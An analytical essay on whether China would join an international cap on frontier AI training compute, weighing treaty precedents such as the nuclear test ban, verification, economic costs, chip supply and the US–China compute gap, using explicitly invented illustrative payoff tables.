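The chance of detecting a breach of a compute cap is partly known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of far smaller facilities, anything larger than 16 H100s. The paper also cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI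 was looking only for large sites and using public sources, so inspectors and intelligence services could do better.

It is harder to say what a great power would lose if caught breaking a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects only minor material penalties unless members can switch off each other's chips. If penalties are minor, reputation would be the main reason to comply. A member could also leave openly. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. A short notice period makes joining less risky for a state, but it also means that state can rely less on other members' commitments.

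### A test ban and a compute cap in invented numbers

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, only to show how the entries interact. They are not estimates of China's real gains and losses.

| Entry | Test ban | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Security from rivals' restraint | 3 | 8 |
| Side payments | 1 | 1 |
| Standing, at a weight of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Economic cost | 0 | 10 |
| Military value forgone | 5 | 5 |
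| Cost of being inspected | 1 | 4 |
| Net gain from joining, at a weight of 1 | +2 | −6 |
| Weight on standing needed to join | above 0.5 | above 2.5 |

At a weight of 1, the state joins the test ban but rejects the cap because of its economic cost. If that cost were zero, as it is for the test ban, the state's net gain from the cap would be +4. Removing only the military cost would bring the net gain to −1, and removing only the cost of inspection would bring it to −2. The net gain would also become positive if the security gain rose from 8 to more than 14. That might happen if China's leaders became convinced that an AI race was likely to end in disaster.

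For the cap to be worth joining, officials would have to give standing a great deal of weight. Without standing, the cap's losses exceed its gains by 10. The standing at stake is worth 4, so its weight must exceed 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. Officials would have to value the world's approval at more than two and a half times its practical benefits to them. For the test ban, a weight of 0.5 is enough, so even a government that valued reputation only for its practical benefits would sign. Assuming that both agreements bring the same standing probably overstates the cap's, since developing countries had demanded a test ban for decades. If the cap brought half as much standing, the weight would have to exceed 5.

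Suppose that getting caught also brings blame, which adds a loss of 6 at a weight of 1. A state caught violating the test ban would then lose 2 + 6 = 8. A full-size secret test that would gain it 4 isn't worth the risk, because an 80 percent chance of detection makes the expected loss 6.4. A very small test muffled in a cavity might gain it only 1, but a 10 percent chance of detection makes the expected loss 0.8. The state would therefore run the small test unless the weight were above 1.2.

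Suppose a hidden training run that breaks the cap would gain the state 8 and has a 40 percent chance of being detected. The state will keep the cap only if it would lose more than 20 if caught, which requires a weight above 3. At a weight of 2.7, it would join and then cheat. Now suppose stricter inspection doubles the chance of detection to 80 percent but raises the cost of being inspected from 4 to 6, because inspectors see more secrets. A weight of about 2.2 is then enough for the state to keep the cap, but it needs a weight above 3 to join. At 2.7, the same state would refuse a limit it would have kept, because breaking a promise brings more blame than never making one.

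Socialization affects the calculation through the weight. What Johnston calls social influence amounts to a weight above 1, meaning that officials value approval beyond the benefits it brings. Persuasion can work in other ways. It may convince officials that uncontrolled AI is dangerous, which raises the security entry and fits easily with the instrumental reading. In its deeper form, it removes cheating from the options officials consider, so they never make the second calculation. This would show in a case like the muffled test, where cheating takes few resources and is fairly safe.

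An analyst can choose such a weight afterwards to fit any decision, but has less freedom to do so if the same weight must fit several decisions. Each burdensome agreement that China signed sets a minimum for the weight, and each one it refused sets a maximum, provided the other entries are roughly right. In the example, signing the test ban shows only that the weight was above 0.5, which is far below 2.5. China's refusal of the landmine convention would set a maximum, although Johnston could answer that less standing was at stake there.

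### Easy treaties and deep ones

A long list of agreements signed and kept may also prove less than it seems to, because the agreements may have been easy to keep. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favors budget cuts attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and in a neighboring district that has cut nothing. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

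States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect to break. This creates a selection problem because the treaties that exist are mostly ones that states found easy to keep. Good compliance with them therefore doesn't show what states would do under harder ones. How hard a treaty is to keep depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway.

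Deeper agreements need stronger punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In Downs and colleagues' model of two countries cutting tariffs, a cut of 5 percent holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation, but a cut of more than about 37 percent doesn't hold even if the retaliation would last forever.

Downs and colleagues' main evidence from arms control is that Cold War agreements with little enforcement were mostly shallow. The second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The 1991 START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, but they doubt that it was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing.

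The Washington naval treaty, one of the precedents for a numerical cap, set deep limits that were badly kept. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers each came to nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless treat the limits on the largest warships as the most successful of the period, because spies could verify them without inspections. Downs and colleagues cite research that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both claims can be true if spies could count battleships but couldn't tell how much cruisers weighed. In that case, counting large data centres would not be enough to verify a compute cap if the rule concerns what happens inside them.

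China's record partly fits the selection argument. China complied least with its missile pledges, which were demanding. The test moratorium fits less well. It was also demanding, and no treaty in force provided for punishing a breach, yet China kept to it for decades, unless the American allegation about 2020 is true. One demanding commitment like this is better evidence about a compute cap than several promises that required almost nothing of China.

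### Breaches that nobody planned

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who think enforcement matters much less, including Chayes and Chayes (1993) in *On Compliance*. In this managerial account, governments usually keep treaties without working out each time whether doing so benefits them, because recalculating takes effort, ministries run on rules, and an official who wants to break a treaty has to persuade all the others. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They admit that no count of cases could prove either this view or the opposite one, that states keep treaties only when it suits them.

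Their point about capacity matters for AI. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulfur pollution requires it to pass laws and then control power stations and drivers. Even rich governments have failed at this kind of supervision. Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear program from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls. A compute cap would likewise require Beijing to supervise companies, which could disagree in good faith about where one training run ends and another begins.

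Chayes and Chayes also think that treaties can survive some cheating, much as police tolerate drivers slightly above the speed limit. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from where the treaty on missile defenses allowed it. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviets eventually agreed to remove the radar. Similar patience might work for a model slightly over a compute cap, but hardly for a secret project to build superintelligence.

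Downs and colleagues reply that better information works best when backed by a penalty. For more than twenty years, oil tankers largely ignored international limits on the oil they discharged at sea. A 1978 agreement required separate ballast tanks instead, and ports could turn away or detain ships without a certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The tanks were also easier to check than the discharges, so the case supports both schools, and it favors rules about hardware over rules about conduct.

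China's missile exports are also open to both interpretations. Under the managerial account, we would expect vague pledges and uneven control over exporters. But if wording and capacity had been the main problem, clearer terms and better export controls should have solved it without much pressure, and Medeiros's evidence suggests that pressure played the larger role.

Only governments conduct nuclear tests, so a Chinese test would almost certainly reflect a decision in Beijing. Under a compute cap, the first breach might come from a company, and other governments would have to work out whether Beijing had ordered it, ignored it or failed to notice.

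## What a limit would cost China's economy

In the invented comparison of a test ban and a compute cap, the state turned down the cap because of the economic cost. The real cost may be just as forbidding. The Chinese state treats AI as a strategic capability central to the country's economic modernization, according to Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*. It is a short step from there to the claim that Beijing would never accept a limit, though Wang doesn't take it. The claim needs three premises:

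- China's plans for growth depend on AI.
- They depend on ever stronger models, and not only on wider use of existing ones.
- The proposed limit would block those stronger models.

If any of these is false, AI could be central to the economy and a limit could still be cheap.

### AI in China's growth plans

The main policy is AI Plus. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the current version in August 2025 as a ten-year program to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to exceed a "penetration rate" of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The policy gives no method for measuring penetration. Its smart devices include phones, computers,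 cars and wearables, so people replacing their old phones could meet much of the target.

The 15th Five-Year Plan makes AI Plus part of national economic policy. The English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, sets a goal for the core digital industries, which include much besides AI, to grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. Their share would rise by a third of a percentage point a year, which adds to growth only if digital firms don't take the business from other firms. The plan classes this goal as "anticipatory", while its binding targets cover areas such as pollution, schooling and grain. It cites weak demand, an ageing population, and pressure on jobs and incomes as reasons China needs new sources of growth.

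The AI industry itself is still small relative to China's economy. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports an official institute's estimate of more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) for 2025, up 40 percent in a year. An industry ministry official gave the same figure in December 2026 and counted over 6,600 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The estimate equals less than 1 percent of China's 2025 GDP, which the state planning agency, NDRC (2026), put at 140.19 trillion yuan. The true share is probably lower, because industry totals often count sales rather than value added.

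Forecasts are much bigger but hard to compare. The head of the NDRC expects "AI-related" industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). Invest in China's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* reports that the research institute CCID expects 12.6 trillion yuan for the "core" industry alone, which ought to be the smaller category. These forecasts are better evidence of official hopes than of what a limit would cost.

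Investment is easier to measure. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (September 2026), a survey of 13 listed Chinese companies, projects that their spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or about 0.7 percent of GDP, and pass 1.2 trillion in 2027. China's computing capacity for AI nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks by 2030, mostly from companies, and that the same program should put about 5 trillion into underground pipes. Computing is one of six kinds of infrastructure that Beijing is building partly to prop up demand, and spending on pipes serves that purpose as well as spending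 on data centres.

A moderate version of the first premise therefore holds. Beijing is counting on AI to raise productivity across the economy, but the plan's table of main indicators has no figure for how much growth AI should bring.

### Wider use or stronger models

Many specialists think China cares more about using AI than about having the best model. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (May 2025) argued that Chinese policymakers worried far more about near-term adoption than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a "diffusion-forward" strategy, in which the gains come from cheaper production and industry-specific applications. Speakers on a Davos panel broadly agreed that China's AI Plus policy deliberately plays down frontier AI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion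 on China's "AI+" Policy*.

If that is right, a cap on frontier training would cost China's economy little. A camera that checks welds doesn't need a model that can do original mathematics, and factories could keep adopting existing models. By December 2026, AI use among major manufacturers had only just passed 30 percent, so years of gains from adoption remain. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openly available models take less computing power to deploy, so China can keep collecting industrial data at scale even without the best chips. Successful controls on training compute might therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage in its physical economy. The commission means this as a warning to Washington, but it should also reassure a Chinese planner who is considering a cap.

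The official texts, however, support both applying AI and advancing the frontier. AI Plus is mostly about applications, but it also calls for better basic models and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. The Five-Year Plan calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and for feasibility studies of such clusters. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* concludes that Beijing is fusing the two aims, and quotes the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The plan covers many other subjects, so its one line about general AI is weak evidence of a national race to build it, but it is some evidence that Beijing is not indifferent.

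Chinese developers' apparent preference for applications may also come partly from scarcity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their different direction to constraints on the industry as well as to policy. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *China's AI financing gap*. Rhodium Group puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 percent of the American level and expects any increase in state support to go to chips rather than to the labs that train frontier models. If developers can't afford to train the largest models, a treaty forbidding those models would cost them nothing now but might cost them a lot once they have the money.

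AI agents make a better model worth more. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed 90 percent of the time. A small improvement in the model can turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that can do a job, and Beijing's adoption targets explicitly include agents. Better models are also valuable in science, the first of the six fields of AI Plus, where a model that can find new materials or drugs is worth more than one that helps write up the results. If AI also does much of the work of improving AI, a country without the best models would lose some of its ability to build the next ones.

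Chinese companies also have frontier AI business to lose. Moonshot's Kimi can compete with leading American models on tests of ability, and Alibaba's Qwen has become popular with some Silicon Valley companies, according to Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. But all of China's AI models together still bring in only about $10.7 billion a year, or around 0.05 percent of GDP, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

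The diffusion argument is therefore fairly convincing for the next few years, while most Chinese companies have hardly begun to use existing models. It is much weaker over ten years, because the easy applications will run out and the best models elsewhere might do things that wider use of today's models can't match.

### What each kind of limit would block

A notice requirement or a short waiting period would block little or nothing. The third premise is about stronger measures, and their design matters a great deal.

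The mildest of these is a fixed cap on the size of a single training run. Companies could still run all their existing models, use more computing power for each answer, and find more efficient ways to train. With the threefold yearly efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues cite, models would keep improving under the cap, but more slowly than without it, and the gap would widen.

The table below roughly estimates the gap. It assumes a cap equal to the largest Chinese training run today, and that without a cap such runs would grow 2.77 times a year, as China's computing capacity did in the year to June 2026. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better algorithms, with today's largest run set to 1.

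| Years under the cap | Effective compute with the cap | Effective compute without it | Years behind | Years behind if efficiency research also stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 69 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 570 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 40,000 | 2.4 | 5 |

Each year under the cap would put developers about half a year further behind where they would have been without it. The delay would be shorter if a shortage of money or chips would have slowed the growth of their training runs anyway. If runs would otherwise grow by only 50 percent a year, developers would lose about a quarter of a year for each year under the cap. The delay would be longer if efficiency gains depend on experiments with ever larger models.

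A ban on research into better training methods, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would stop developers from training better models within the computing cap, so each year they would fall another full year behind where they would otherwise be. Using half of its AI computing capacity in June 2026, China could have reached the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 minutes. It would have to use nearly all of those chips for something other than training large models. The chips could still run existing models, so China could mostly still pursue the adoption goals of AI Plus, but it would have to give up the Five-Year Plan's search for general AI.

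A limit on total computing power would hurt sooner, because running models takes the same chips as training them. The present shortage, which American export controls have made worse, suggests what the effects would be. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Moonshot warned that losing access to rented computers abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). A training cap would probably delay models too, but slower cloud growth would also affect the ordinary companies that Beijing most wants to adopt AI.

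The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American controls on computing power do not account for what advanced AI could do for health care, climate science and green technology. That objection is strong against a limit on total compute but weaker against a cap on training runs, especially one that exempts specialized models.

### A low and a high estimate

The delay can be turned into a rough figure for lost growth:

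*GDP lost = growth AI would add each year × share that needs the blocked models × years of delay*

The low estimate assumes that the diffusion side is right and that the limit is a simple cap on training runs. It assumes AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if it improved freely, about what the Five-Year Plan's digital target implies, and that a quarter of this depends on models above the cap. The high estimate assumes that AI would add 1.5 points, that three quarters of this depends on blocked models, and that the limit also bans efficiency research. Apart from the 0.3, these inputs are guesses, chosen to be far apart but not absurd. The yuan figures use 2025 GDP and ignore compounding.

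| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Growth AI would add each year | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Share that needs the blocked models | 25% | 75% |
| Delay after five years | 2.4 years | 5 years |
| GDP lost in the fifth year | 0.2%, or 250 billion yuan ($38 billion) | 5.6%, or 7.9 trillion yuan ($1.2 trillion) |
| Total lost over five years | 0.8 trillion yuan | 24 trillion yuan |

In the low case, a growth rate of 5 percent would fall to 4.96 percent, a change too small to notice in the statistics. In the high case it would fall to about 3.9 percent, which would matter a great deal to a government that wants to double GDP per person between 2020 and 2035.

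The high figure is about 31 times the low one. A factor of five comes from uncertainty about how much AI adds to growth, a factor of three from how much of that growth depends on frontier AI, and a factor of two from the length of the delay. Negotiators can change the delay directly, and they can change the share that depends on frontier AI by setting the cap higher or lower, but they can't change how much AI adds to growth, which is the largest uncertainty.

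Both figures leave out some savings. Revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's AI spending, and the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. A cap that also bound their rivals would let these companies skip the most expensive training runs. Whether the economy gained would depend on what they did with the money. Demand is weak, according to the Five-Year Plan, so they might leave some of it unspent.

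If AI could take over most research, growth might speed up by far more than the high estimate of 1.5 points, and a limit would cost correspondingly more. But AI that strong is also the most likely to escape control or give a rival a decisive lead. The economic cost and the security gain from a limit would therefore tend to rise together, and a Chinese leader who believed the highest forecasts for AI would have the strongest reasons both for and against signing.

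Beijing sometimes puts other goals ahead of business in AI. Wang notes that it blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus on national security grounds, and that a Chinese court ruled it illegal to fire a worker because AI had taken over the job. These are small sacrifices compared with a compute cap, but they show that companies can't veto a loss the leadership has decided to accept. Wang also describes a system in which companies would hardly dare to argue in public.

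### Compared with ending nuclear tests

When China signed the test ban, its civilian economy had almost nothing at stake. The ban ruled out "peaceful" nuclear explosions for jobs such as excavation, but China had already stopped asking for those, and nuclear power stations don't need test explosions. Other commitments did cost some industries money. Missile makers lost sales, and chemical companies had to file declarations and accept inspections, but neither commitment held back a technology that Beijing expected to boost the whole economy.

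Even so, the economic cost alone doesn't rule out a Chinese signature. In the invented comparison, the cap had an economic cost of 10 and a net gain of −6. If 10 stands for the high estimate, the low estimate is about 0.3, which raises the net gain to almost +4. So China might well accept a simple cap on training runs if its leaders believed the diffusion argument, even if they valued standing only for its practical benefits, as the instrumental reading assumes. Socialization or a great fear of AI would probably be needed to explain a signature only if the cost were near the high estimate.

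Thirty years after China signed the test ban, its civilian cost is still close to zero, while a fixed cap becomes more expensive every year. China could join in good faith when the cap cost it little and find five years later that keeping to it had become a real sacrifice. Raising the cap on a schedule would hold the cost down, but only by letting models become more capable faster, which a strong limit is meant to prevent.

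## Which country a compute cap would hold back

A cap that restricted China considerably might still appeal to Beijing if it restricted the United States more. The effect on each country depends on how close its developers already are to the cap and how much computing power it would have left for uses the cap doesn't cover. A cap could hold back only American companies, or it could stop both countries at their current levels, with the Americans ahead.

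### Who has the computing power

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, so a cap would mostly concern those two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that the United States has 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself.

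Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to a separate Epoch AI count that leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then (one H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that does the work of one H100). Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total, which would bring the Chinese share to 7 or 8 percent. The smuggling estimate doesn't cover computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

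The gap is larger between individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site is probably one of the largest in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

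If the chips run at the H100's ordinary speed and are busy half the time, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could still perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Colossus 2 could do it in two days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take Horinger more than nine months and Colossus 2 about three weeks. So China probably has the hardware for a run of 10^26, if someone is willing to take the chips away from other work for a month, but the American advantage becomes much harder to overcome at 10^27.

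### What China can buy, rent and make

The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China. Since January 2026, the best chip a Chinese company may buy has been Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100 that is one generation behind the current Blackwell chips, and each sale needs a licence. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make itself this year.

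Orders have been weak, and Beijing is part of the reason. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese officials told AI companies to run their models on domestic chips while the government considered whether to allow them H200s for advanced research. A Brookings commentary declared the United States out of China's AI chip market. Beijing is holding back a million good chips from its own developers, so it is evidently willing to accept slower models for a while to build up a domestic chip industry.

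Chinese companies used to get around the ban easily by renting, since American rules generally let them use restricted chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must also identify who uses them. Ten days earlier, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*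 (2026) reported that Nvidia had already set its overseas partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall. Domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, but Nvidia's still dominated frontier training (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times Huawei's output. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of this memory would raise Huawei's output to only about 11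 percent of Nvidia's.

Smuggled or rented chips have kept Chinese developers closer than these numbers suggest. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models. In six models released since April 2026, including ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, it found traces of starting values that match Blackwell chips. The traces show which hardware created the starting values but only suggest which hardware did the training. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, about five times the power capacity of Horinger (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

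### Four caps and the models they would have forbidden

The largest known training runs are American. Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training used about 5×10^26 FLOP and was still the largest known run in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI.

Then, in early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the best models don't always need that much. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many used far less, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, thinks the biggest Claude models are exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov guesses about 3×10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and perhaps 1.5×10^27 for a run that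 Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

The largest openly available Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. There seems to be no public figure for its training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times DeepSeek-V3's total. With the same proportion in use and the same amount of data, Kimi K3 would have taken about 1.4×10^25 FLOP. Halving the proportion would lower the estimate to 7×10^24, while doubling the data instead would raise it to nearly 3×10^25.

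| Cap on one training run | American models it would have forbidden | Chinese models it would have forbidden | Whom it holds back in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5×10^24), Grok 3, Grok 4, probably nearly all Claude models of 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 (3×10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (4×10^24), Kimi K3 | Both, with the present gap frozen |
| 10^25 FLOP | Grok 3, Grok 4, probably most Claude models of 2026 | Probably Kimi K3 | Both, the United States much more |
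| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, Grok 4, probably Claude Fable 5.0 | None known | The United States only |
| 10^27 FLOP | None known | None known | Nobody yet; the United States first |

The figures for gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 come from Scher and colleagues. The table leaves out OpenAI's and Google's strongest models because there are no reliable figures for their training compute. Those models would most likely appear in the first two rows, with the Claude models.

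Fewer American models exceed 10^26 than one might expect. A cap at that level would have stopped both Grok models but left Anthropic free to release most of its models, so it would slow the American frontier less than the size of the largest training run implies. This is unwelcome for anyone who wants a cap to stop dangerous models, and backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The disclosure also makes Epoch AI's earlier projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 look less certain, since Epoch extrapolated from the growth of training runs.

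China would take some time to reach the higher caps. If its largest training runs grow 2.77 times a year, as its computing capacity recently did, they will rise from 1.4×10^25 to 10^26 by about mid-2028 and 10^27 by the autumn of 2030. American chip rules could delay both dates. A large state-backed run could bring the first date forward, since Horinger alone could complete a 10^26 run in a month.

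### Does a slowdown help the country behind?

American critics of AI arms control think an agreement would hold back China's rivals more than China. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, gives two reasons why China would want one. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat. The second is that China knows it is behind in both foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down "while China tries to speed up." Dodge and Hochberg would rather have Washington unilaterally deny China chips, software and talent.

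Much of the argument depends on the quoted phrase. China would gain if it sped up while others slowed down, but a cap that both sides kept would slow China too. The second reason therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that China cheats, in which case the second reason isn't really separate from the first. The other is that the cap is set at a level American developers have reached and Chinese developers haven't, in which case the critics are right even if China complies fully.

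The 10^26 cap fits this description. Grok 4 used about 36 times as much compute as Kimi K3 is estimated to have used. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If American runs kept up that pace and Chinese runs grew 2.77 times a year, the ratio would pass 100 within two years. Under a cap of 10^26, it would instead fall to 1 by mid-2028, as Chinese runs reached the cap. The American advantage that matters is smaller, because a Claude model trained just under the cap used about 7 times as much compute as Kimi K3, but it would shrink in the same way.

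Chinese commentators, and some analysts elsewhere, reach the opposite conclusion, that a slowdown would lock in an American advantage. They can cite Anthropic, which has written about a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead" by tightening controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes pacing frontier AI development while keeping the export controls, so a reader in Beijing could understandably see the two proposals as one plan.

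The 10^24 compute cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave American companies with better models than Chinese companies have, including some that haven't been released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, noted three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them clearly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead but keep the lead it has, much as the test ban left China behind in warhead design. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft.

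A cap that froze the American lead would help China if the gap were otherwise going to widen, but Chinese officials who expect to catch up would see it as holding them back. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind. Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightens its controls and American companies crack down on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Judging by the evidence about chips, the gap in computing power will probably widen for at least two more years, so the argument that a cap would hold China back is weaker now than it would be if China had a working substitute for Nvidia. Kimi K3 is a reason for some doubt, because it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot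 published, with far fewer chips behind it.

A developer short of computing power can narrow the gap in other ways. Epoch AI describes three, which are finding better methods faster than richer rivals do, copying those rivals' methods, and using the rivals' models to help train its own. A simple cap on the size of runs leaves all three open, which again favours the country behind. The draft treaty would ban most of the research behind the first two, so a nine-month lead in methods would last as long as the treaty. With methods improving threefold a year, that lead is equivalent to a factor of about 2.3 in compute, much less than the factor of 36.

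The computing power that the cap doesn't limit, however, would favor the United States. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a minority of the computing power that developers spend on research. Most of the rest goes to experiments and runs that never become products. So even if every final run were limited to 10^26, American developers could use their sevenfold advantage to test more ideas, do more of their research with AI agents and serve more customers. A cap on each country's total computing power would remove this advantage if the limit were the same for both. Freezing each country at its present total would be easier to negotiate, because neither would have to switch anything off, but it would fix the seven-to-one ratio in law.

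The treatment of chip controls may matter more to Beijing than the number in the treaty. If training runs were capped at 10^26 operations and the export controls stayed, China could catch up on the size of its runs but not on experiments or on running models for users, and its plans for wider AI use depend on the latter. If Washington lifted the controls in exchange for China's signature, China would get hardware that it would keep after the cap ended. American critics would object strongly, with some reason.

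The length of the cap matters for a similar reason. A cap of 10^26 that lasted only until 2028 would hold back American companies the whole time and Chinese ones hardly at all. But once it ended, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^27 in three weeks, and China's gain might disappear within a few months. A longer cap would make the gain last, but it would eventually hold back Chinese companies too. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold over key parts of the chip industry has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, Washington would benefit most from signing a freeze on chip totals early, and Beijing would have a reason to delay one.

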